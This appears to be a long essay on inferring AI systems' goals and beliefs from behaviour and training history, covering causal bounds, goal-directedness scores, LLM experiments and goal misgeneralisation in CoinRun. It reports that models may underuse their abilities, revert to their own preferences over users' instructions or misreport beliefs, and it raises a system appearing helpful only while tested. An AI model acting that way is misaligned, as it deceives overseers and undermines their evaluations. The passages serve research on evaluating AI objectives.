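The gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give this range as two lower bounds, −0.4 for the gap of 1 over 0 and −0.8 for the gap of 0 over 1. Because both are negative, the assistant could consider either treatment worse. The records still narrow the range, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1. If the assistant prefers treatment 0, it expects that treatment to cure at most 40 more patients in a hundred than treatment 1.

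A system is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. With ten, weak predictability could be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous treatment.

The main theorem states when this is possible. For an intervention that sets Z to z, and with no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

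> P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z).

The left-hand side is the least that d could be worth, and the right-hand side is the most that d* could be worth. The inequality therefore holds when d's lead among patients whose blood pressure was already z exceeds the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. In the example, treatment 1 has a lead of 0.2 and the drug changes the blood pressure of 0.6 of the patients, so the inequality fails. Suppose instead that nine patients in ten already had high blood pressure, and that treatment 1 cured eight of those nine while treatment 0 cured three. The lead would be 0.5 and the share only 0.1, so a grounded assistant would have to prescribe treatment 1. When the inequality fails for every alternative, a better analysis of the same records won't help, because Bellot and colleagues show how to construct two world models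 that fit the records and lead to opposite choices.

Records from several environments can narrow the range. For instance, if a new ward will fix both blood pressure and diet, the observer can use records from wards that fixed only one of them. The observer takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound across these wards, provided that the assistant is grounded in all of them.

At the other extreme, the assistant may know that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. Its preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever it did in training. Bellot and colleagues also consider a move to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40 per cent in training. If the assistant knows this figure but not the reason for it, the lower bounds for patients with high blood pressure are −0.55 and −1. These bounds may be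 looser than necessary, so the assistant could be more predictable than they imply.

### Mistaken beliefs and substitute goals

An assistant might have slightly wrong beliefs even about the training hospital. If its beliefs can misplace up to a tenth of the probability, the lower bounds in the example with the second drug fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues estimated these figures by sampling, which can miss the extremes, and shifting a tenth of the probability in the least favourable way gives −0.6 and −0.9. An assistant might also fail to notice small differences in utility. The observer can then rule out a treatment only if another beats it by more than a threshold λ in every world model that fits the records.

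A more serious possibility is that the assistant learned to pursue a substitute for recovery, such as its own notion of how the disease progresses. If the observer can assume that the substitute counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover by the hospital's measure, the lower bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. Without any assumption about this relationship, both bounds are −1, and the records are no use for prediction. To predict the assistant, an observer therefore has to know something about its objective beforehand.

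Assumptions about causes have the opposite effect. If the assistant believes that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, it will expect patients on the second drug to respond like those whose blood pressure was already high. Among those patients, treatment 1 cured all who received it and treatment 0 cured half, so the assistant will prescribe treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues assume only that there is no such hidden factor among patients who share some recorded characteristic, and show that even this weaker assumption tightens the bounds.

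The framework also excludes feedback loops, so its bounds may be unreliable for something like the torpedo. It assumes unlimited data, and it doesn't cover an assistant that refuses certain treatments regardless of their expected utility.

### Harm and fairness according to the assistant

Researchers can use the same method to ask whether an assistant believes its decisions are harmful or unfair. Bellot and colleagues define the harm of treatment 1, compared with treatment 0, as the probability that a patient would have recovered with treatment 0 but doesn't with treatment 1. Nobody can give the same patient both treatments under the same conditions, so records can't reveal this probability directly, but they do limit it. In the training hospital, treatment 1 cures everyone with high blood pressure, so it can't harm them in this sense. Treatment 0 cures only one of the three kinds of patient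 with low blood pressure. A grounded assistant must therefore believe treatment 1 harms at most one patient in five.

The fairness measure compares a patient's expected outcome with what it would have been if the patient had belonged to another group, such as a different sex, and received the same treatment. The assistant considers its decision fair if it believes the difference is zero. If 70 per cent of one group recover, the assistant could believe that anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of them would have recovered had they belonged to the other group. The difference could then be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the assistant believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is close to fair. Behaviour does narrow the possible range of a different measure, which compares the groups while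 holding all the patient's other characteristics fixed.

### What an unexpected prescription shows

Suppose the assistant prescribed treatment 1 throughout its training but prescribes treatment 0 to patients on the second drug. An assistant that wants every patient to recover would do the same if it had model B. Doctors who know from a trial that treatment 1 works better with the drug might therefore be wrong to conclude that the assistant never cared about recovery. A surprising action in a new environment does not by itself show that a system has a different objective.

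The doctors could show the assistant the trial results. If it switched to treatment 1, it had probably been wrong about the drug. If it understood the results and still prescribed treatment 0, a different objective would become more plausible.

An action that the theorem rules out is better evidence than one it predicts. If the assistant prescribed treatment 0 with the drug in the hospital where nine in ten patients already had high blood pressure, at least one assumption would be false. The assistant might have an objective other than recovery, hold false beliefs about the hospital, or fail to choose the best option. Prescribing treatment 1, as predicted, would still fit other objectives, such as prescribing it as often as possible.

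### Finding out what the assistant believes

An observer can learn more about an agent's world model if the agent copes with many changes to its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent which does well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. An observer can recover that model from the agent's policies under those changes. An observer would learn much more from an assistant that prescribed well whether a drug raised, lowered or had no effect on blood pressure than from one that had worked in a single hospital.

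*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves a similar result for an agent that can achieve many multi-step goals in one environment. The better the agent performs and the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate its world model has to be. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a preprint of the same work, adds that the result fails for agents that look only one step ahead, because such an agent can act optimally without having learned how likely each outcome is. For example, an assistant that made one prescription at a time might always choose the better treatment without estimating how much better it was.

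*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that in these proofs the agent has an explicit label for its task or environment, and the observer recovers the world model by changing that label and seeing how the policy changes. An agent that has to work out its situation from experience must carry that information in its memory. The proofs also assume that the agent is good at achieving the goals it is given, so they are less useful when an agent does badly and the observer wants to know whether its beliefs or its objective caused the failure.

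An observer can also ask a language model what it believes, or look for its beliefs in its internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues do. Bellot and colleagues do not use what a system says, since it may not match what the system does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that nobody should attribute a belief from a single report, and that the attribution should also meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

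### Testing the assumptions on language models

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether language models use the beliefs they report. They gave four models descriptions of patients from four medical settings (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children). They asked each model for the probability that the patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They didn't assume any particular utility and allowed for some randomness in the choices.

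If the reported probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, the model's decision shouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and setting. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout, but only about 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models became more likely to diagnose the condition as the reported probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations, and only Llama-4 Scout in the fever setting clearly failed this test. Passing both tests would show only that a model acts like some nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs. A sufficiently sophisticated model could pass them while misreporting what it believes.

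Stronger models seem to fit the assumptions better in some respects. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probability weaker models require before acting changes when the same decision is reworded. This effect largely disappears in the strongest models. But even capable models may act in ways that don't fit both their reported probabilities and their instructions.

An assistant's competence also affects its behaviour, separately from its objectives and beliefs. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then checked whether the model used those abilities in a larger task. Most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. A medical assistant with the same weakness might prescribe the wrong treatment because it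 hadn't looked up a patient's other drugs, even if its objective was the patient's recovery and its beliefs about how the drugs interact were correct. Models have improved since early 2025, so these results may overstate the problem for current systems.

The assumption that the observer knows the utility can also fail. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study by Yamin and others, which inferred models' preferences from both their reported beliefs and their decisions. The models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting those users specified. An observer who has told an assistant to maximise recoveries therefore can't assume that it is trying to do so.

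## Attribution by predictive success, tested on a mouse and its cheese

To infer what the medical assistant believed, the observer had to assume what it wanted. Some philosophers think an interpreter can work out both together, by looking for the beliefs and goals that make the best overall sense of what a creature does. On this view, called *interpretationism*, a system has a goal if and only if the hypothesis that it has the goal explains its behaviour well. A mouse wants cheese, for example, if and only if the hypothesis that it wants cheese explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) cites Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett for the view, and stresses that it doesn't require the system to be intelligent or conscious, or to have any particular internal state.

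Dennett calls his version the *intentional stance*. The interpreter treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In one of his examples, an engineer could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits (the physical stance), and a programmer could do so from its program (the design stance). An opponent usually does better by assuming that the computer wants to win and will find a good move.

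Davidson in 1973 and David Lewis in 1974 each published a paper called *Radical Interpretation*, about an interpreter who at first knows nothing about a person's language or mind. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, so the interpreter faces a circle like the one between beliefs and goals. Both philosophers break the circle with a principle of *charity*. Davidson's interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right about the world. Lewis's interpreter credits a man called Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. A further principle requires that these beliefs and desires give Karl good reasons for what he does.

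A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may like cheese, or it may detest cheese and believe that running at it makes it vanish. Charity excludes the second explanation if the mouse has run up to cheese many times, because it has had every chance to learn that the cheese doesn't vanish. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, charity is a normative assumption that the interpreter adopts openly. It can't distinguish the leaver from the presser in a numbered record, since each is equally rational under the swapped interpretation. It is also harder to apply to an AI system than to a mouse, because people have much less idea what the system ought to want.

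### A mouse that runs in circles

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that the demand for good reasons excludes very little by itself, even though most behaviour doesn't seem to serve any goal. In the paper's framework, an interpreter attributes a goal and beliefs together by describing an imaginary environment in which a certain event counts as success. The interpreter treats the system as believing that it is in this environment and wanting success to happen at least once. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would give a higher chance of success there.

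They prove that for every policy without randomness there is an attribution that makes it the single best policy. If a mouse runs in circles, the interpreter can say it believes that cheese will arrive as long as it keeps circling, and that a step in any other direction will lose the cheese forever. Circling is then the only sensible thing for it to do. The same applies to a clock. A policy that involves chance can always be one of the best, but never the single best, because the policies it mixes must each do equally well. An observer therefore can't recognise an agent by checking whether its behaviour is ideal for *some* combination of goal and beliefs.

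Requiring the beliefs to change rationally over time doesn't exclude much either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after the next observation. Oddly, the interpreter must also assume when updating that the system hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose the mouse wants to find cheese at least once and can't tell whether it has. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has, and that it is now in a maze with more cheese on the left. Otherwise it has found none, and is in a maze with cheese on the right. It should go right, as if it were certain of being in the less likely maze, because its choice matters only if it hasn't succeeded.

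McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank attributions, but they suspect that considering limits on a system's memory or reasoning may help. For now, we have to rule out the circling mouse's strange belief by using the other part of charity, the assumption that creatures are mostly right about their surroundings.

### Predicting a mouse better than a coin does

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make that assumption and turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end. The observer records which side the cheese is on (S), which way the mouse goes (D) and whether it gets the cheese (T). The observer then treats D as a decision made to maximise a utility U that depends on T, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. This hypothetical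 mouse acts on the actual consequences of its moves, so the observer can't save a bad hypothesis by inventing beliefs for it.

The hypothesis has to allow for clumsy mice. For each level of expected utility that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. With a single decision, these policies have the form

> π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]).

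This is the noisy agent from the work on inverse reinforcement learning, with a number β for how strongly it favours the better option. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it takes the better option more and more reliably. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

> MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here Π_U is the set of noisy policies for U, Pa_D is what the decision directly depends on, and |D| is the number of options. The first logarithm is higher when the noisy policy assigns a higher probability to what the mouse does. The second is what an observer would get by treating all options as equally likely. The score is therefore the greatest improvement over uniform guessing that any noisy policy for U can provide.

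Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The noisy cheese-seeker does the same if β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, and a coin's is log ½ ≈ −0.69. The difference is 0.19 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The same calculation gives the scores of other mice:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | Score in nats |
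|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Never | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

These numbers measure evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 runs out of 20, that record is about 47 times as probable for the noisy cheese-seeker as for a coin. A record of 20 out of 20 is about a million times as probable for a perfect cheese-seeker as for a coin. Decisions with more options can provide more evidence, so a score from a large maze isn't directly comparable with one from a corridor.

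If the observer plugged a utility into the usual noisy model with β fixed, doubling the points for cheese would make the same perfect mouse look more goal-directed. MEG lets β vary, so multiplying the utility by any number except zero doesn't change the score.

That includes negative numbers, so a mouse that always avoids cheese gets the same score of 0.69 as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. The cheese-seeking mouse would then score positively for wanting cheese and negatively for wanting to avoid it. This again relies on the normative assumption that agents usually do better than chance.

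### Searching for the best utility

If the observer doesn't know which utility to try, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utilities. For the mouse and its cheese, there are effectively three: preferring to have the cheese, preferring not to have it, and not caring. In larger environments, they represent the utility with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best utility, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

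They tested both versions in Cliff World, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top edge. On 30 per cent of moves, wind pushes it an extra square up. The goal is worth 10 points, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

The first experiment replaced some of a good agent's moves with random ones. An agent that always made the best move scored 37.8 for the environment's own reward. That score fell to 2.4 with one random move in ten, and to 0.2 with five in ten. Searching for the utility that best predicted the agent's moves gave scores of 26.1 and 2.9 at the same two noise levels. A likely reason for the sharp drop in the environment-reward score is that the noisy agents in the formula make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these agents made random moves just as often beside the cliff as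 anywhere else.

The second experiment made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to as many as four. A perfect agent's score for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, though the score was slightly higher, at 18.9, with four. The utility found by searching still scored between 32 and 36. The agent consistently went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the environment's reward did. An observer who took the best predictor to be the agent's objective would have chosen something narrower than the reward the agent was maximising. Starting the agent somewhere else would probably have exposed the mistake.

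The search has to exclude some utilities. If a utility can depend on the agent's own actions, any deterministic agent, such as the mouse that runs in circles, gets the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables that leave out the actions, such as the squares the agent visits. They note that one could also penalise complicated utilities.

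### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test such definitions on three awkward cases. First they remove the cheese, so that no route through the maze is better than any other and wandering looks the same as searching. Then they replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, and finally the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that in each case random behaviour is indistinguishable from the best possible pursuit of the goal.

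MEG already gives a score of zero in all three cases. When every policy has the same expected utility, the most random one chooses uniformly among the options, so the hypothesis predicts no better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for systems whose decisions have no causal influence on the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this proof applies when there is no cheese and may apply to the stone. They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's moves lead to different places on the way. But the proof only needs all policies to have the same expected utility, so it seems to apply there too.

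Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so all behaviours there count as equally goal-directed. This is not a problem if the score measures evidence of a goal, since behaviour in such a maze provides no evidence. A hungry mouse in an empty maze may still want cheese, like the salmon whose stream has dried up. To find out, the observer has to watch the mouse in a maze with cheese and assume that its goal is the same in both mazes.

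A stone rolling down a slope is a more serious problem than one that stays still. If an observer treats its direction as a choice between uphill and downhill, the stone scores 0.69 for wanting to be at the bottom, the same as a perfect mouse, because it always goes downhill. This supposed goal predicts the stone's path better than random guessing, but elementary physics predicts it at least as well. Dennett recommends the intentional stance for systems where it is more useful than the physical stance, and a comparison with random guessing doesn't test that. Laurent Orseau and others proposed a method in 2018 that comes closer to testing this. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as estimating the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

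Other agents cause difficulties too. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in one maze, where each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram now contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow, and methods from game theory quickly require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. An observer interested in only one mouse may be able to avoid these problems by treating the other as part of the environment, but only if the other mouse responds in a stable way.

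### Cheese, yellow cheese and an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. If it wants to obtain cheese, would legal ownership be enough? In general, they ask how to distinguish a system whose goal is a state described by n propositions from one whose goal includes one more proposition.

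Suppose every piece of cheese has been yellow, and the observer is considering three goals: cheese, yellow things and yellow cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 for each. The observer now adds an equal number of runs with white cheese on one side and yellow soap on the other, and the mouse always takes the cheese. Averaged over all the runs, the scores are:

| Proposed goal | Prediction for the new runs | Average score |
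|---|---|---|
| Cheese | It goes to the white cheese | 0.69 |
| Yellow things | It goes to the soap | 0 |
| Yellow cheese | It has no preference | 0.35 |

The new runs distinguish between the three candidate goals, as the lamp did between light and oxygen for the plankton. They don't test other possible goals, such as one that excludes cream cheese.

An observer who also records the colour can still use any utility that depends only on whether the mouse gets cheese. Recording more details can therefore raise the highest score but never lower it, so searching over utilities doesn't determine how detailed the attributed goal should be. The observer has to decide when a gain in score is too small to justify a more detailed goal. A penalty for complexity would help, but someone would have to choose its size.

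The score can't always distinguish a goal from a means to it either. If getting the cheese is the only way the mouse can affect its hunger, a theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that the mouse will appear at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards ending its hunger. To tell the two apart, the observer would need to give the mouse another way to end its hunger.

Like the strict behaviourist, an interpretationist can say that if two goals give the same predictions in every possible situation, there is no fact about which one the mouse has. If their predictions differ in some situation that hasn't occurred yet, the two goals are different, but the observer's records don't show which one correctly describes the mouse.

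### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system, and several interpretations can be equally valid. The observer's choice of variables can change the score even when the mouse stays the same. Suppose the mouse always goes where it smells cheese, and its sense of smell is right 80 per cent of the time. An observer who records only where the cheese is will give the mouse a score of 0.19, while one who also records what the mouse smells can predict every move and will give it 0.69.

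The score also depends on which runs are chosen. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment.

But both observers of the mouse are correct, and anyone who used the same variables and the same runs would get the same results. Speed is relative in a similar way. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a passing car, and people can measure either. An attribution can also be wrong. "The mouse wants yellow things" failed to predict the mouse's behaviour once the observer brought in the soap, and no choice of β would fix that. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single score belongs to the mouse alone, but some attributions are still better than others.

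They accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to simulate many interacting agents and watch for features such as persistence, without trying to detect or define goals. But judging persistence, like measuring error, requires the observer to propose an outcome first.

### Separating willingness from ability

A mouse with a poor nose may be trying as hard as it can. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* therefore compares what a system achieves with what it could have achieved. If R is its total reward on a task, its goal-directedness is

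> GD = (E[R achieved] − E[R at random]) / (E[R with full use of its abilities] − E[R at random]).

A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it often fails, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. With +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, a mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time averages 0.6. If its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time, 0.6 is the best average it could achieve, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. If its nose is always right, it could have averaged 1, so it scores 0.6/1 = 0.6. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach might handle the stone and the black hole. For both, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which is arguably the correct result.

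The researchers applied the formula to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models moved simulated blocks by typing commands. In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of 10 per cent.

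To estimate a model's ability, the researchers asked it separately to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times with errors of that size. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulation predicts 17.5 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8.

Every model took fewer measurements of each block when it also had to build something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them. In another task, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers, while a fifth of their moves went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted a fifth of the replies. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified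 towers, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked in that order on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but it still fell well short of its estimated ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

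These results depend on the assumption that a small task takes less motivation than a large one. A model might also do worse on the large task because the conversation is longer. To check this, Gemini models were given the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. They generally did better than on the full task, so length can't be the whole explanation. It is harder to rule out that the models were pursuing something else. If training had rewarded short answers, a model that measured each block only once might have been using its full abilities to finish quickly. The study measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. It also leaves out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

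### Interpreting language models

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models through a problem about names. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it traces back to an author who meant him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a completely new sentence can inherit its meaning this way, from the words and structures in the training text.

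But suppose a model draws a figure and makes up a name for it. The name can't have inherited its reference, because nobody has used it for that figure before. We could easily explain how the name refers to the figure if the model *intended* to name it. If interpretationism is true, the success of this explanation is evidence that the model has intentions, along with beliefs and desires.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. They hold that a language model's words have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. They conclude that the words are meaningless, which presumably includes the new name. An interpretationist would reject the claim that the model can't plausibly have these intentions if attributing them explained its behaviour well enough. The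 dispute then depends on what it takes to have an intention, which the example of the name can't settle.

Another reply accepts the interpretationist's standard but questions whether language models meet it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. For example, if a model argues for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next, the hypothesis that it wants to promote the tax predicts little. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of rich plans in how language models play games, but don't consider it decisive.

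The instability may come partly from how the observer describes the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that when a system takes instructions, an observer can see how goal-directed it is only by including the instruction among the target variables. The goal "do what the user asks" may predict the system's behaviour in both conversations about the tax. MacDermott and colleagues also warn against scoring a language model on the text it produces, because that text consists of the model's own actions. Scoring it on an outcome of the text, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests, would be more informative.

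A goal that predicts a system's behaviour very well can still be the wrong one if the observer has seen only one kind of situation. Arghal and colleagues argue that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives as systems become more capable, because a system with other objectives may find it useful to appear helpful. "It wants to help" and "it wants to appear helpful while people are testing it" get the same score on any record that contains only tests the system recognised. An interpretationist can still say one is false, because they predict different behaviour when the system thinks nobody is testing it.

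## Attribution by training history, tested on a game agent and its coin

An observer who can't tell from a system's behaviour which of two goals it has may still know how it was trained. Developers usually can't explain what each number inside a neural network does, but they know what they rewarded and which environments they trained it in. Those facts can suggest a goal, but they don't establish it. An experiment with a simple video game shows that an agent rewarded for collecting coins can learn to collect them without that being its goal.

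### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't trained on. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character gets the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

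Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind. The coin was worth 10 points and was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers tested them on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

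This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its abilities in a new kind of environment but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ through an environment. One treats it as the path of an agent with some reward R, and the other as the path of a *device* d, which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything:

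> p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)
>
> p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability the observer gives each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment but its paths there are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid world. Paths that led straight to where the goal used to be were about eight million times as probable for an agent as for a device. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route were more probable for a device. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on watching the agents.

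If "the prize" means whatever the character has just reached when the reward arrives, then both the coin and the end of the level qualified every time in training. Only the coin caused the reward, as removing it would have shown. But every training level had its coin at the end, so this difference never made one policy score higher than another.

Two laboratories could train agents on these levels with different rewards, one giving 10 points for touching the coin and the other giving 10 points for reaching the end. If the character always does both at the same moment, the agents will always receive the same reward. If the laboratories also start with identical networks and use the same random numbers, every adjustment will be the same, and they will finish with identical agents. An observer who knows which reward the developers wrote into the game therefore still can't tell which of the two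 goals the agent learned.

### What moving the coin revealed

The test was strong evidence against the claim that the agent's goal was to reach the coin wherever it was. It didn't show that the goal was to reach the end of the level, because the agent might have been heading for a tall wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by letting the character pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

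The training method uses two connected networks, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall, before it passed through. A visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. Although the two networks had the same training history, the actor's behaviour is best described as moving right, while the critic's estimates are best described as placing value on being at the wall.

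It is less clear whether the actor ignored the coin altogether. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their trained agents missed it somewhat less often, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right. They attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was just behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall. Skill is a plausible explanation of their result, but Langosco and colleagues' comparison leaves open the possibility that trained agents are weakly drawn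 to the coin.

Training history is better evidence when it includes environments that separate the candidate goals. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in it. An observer who knew that the coin had moved during training would have had good reason to predict that the agent would follow it.

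Training may contain too few of these environments to affect which goal the agent learns. If the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand, an agent that always misses it there still collects 99.9 per cent of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that ordinary training can produce agents with the wrong goal because they score almost as well as agents with the right one. It recommends training that concentrates on situations where the agent's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible result, is large. An agent that runs past coins has a large regret in the levels where the two goals require different behaviour, so it would train on many more of them.

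When the record contains no such levels, someone has to supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. An algorithm called ACE then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. Both fitted the original training equally well, so a person would have to choose between them by looking at a picture of each. When the coin reward was chosen, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42 per cent. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check, but the experiment shows how little the developers' original reward specified about the intended goal.

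Which goal an agent learns in such cases depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Its training was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking diagonal lines. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a different maze, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required keys, and trained it with twice as many chests as keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of its keys in the corner of the screen.

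### What a heart is for

Some philosophers hold that a history of selection can be what gives something its purpose, as well as evidence about that purpose. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this account allows for malfunction. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. If its function were just the causal role it currently fills, it would have lost that function when it failed.

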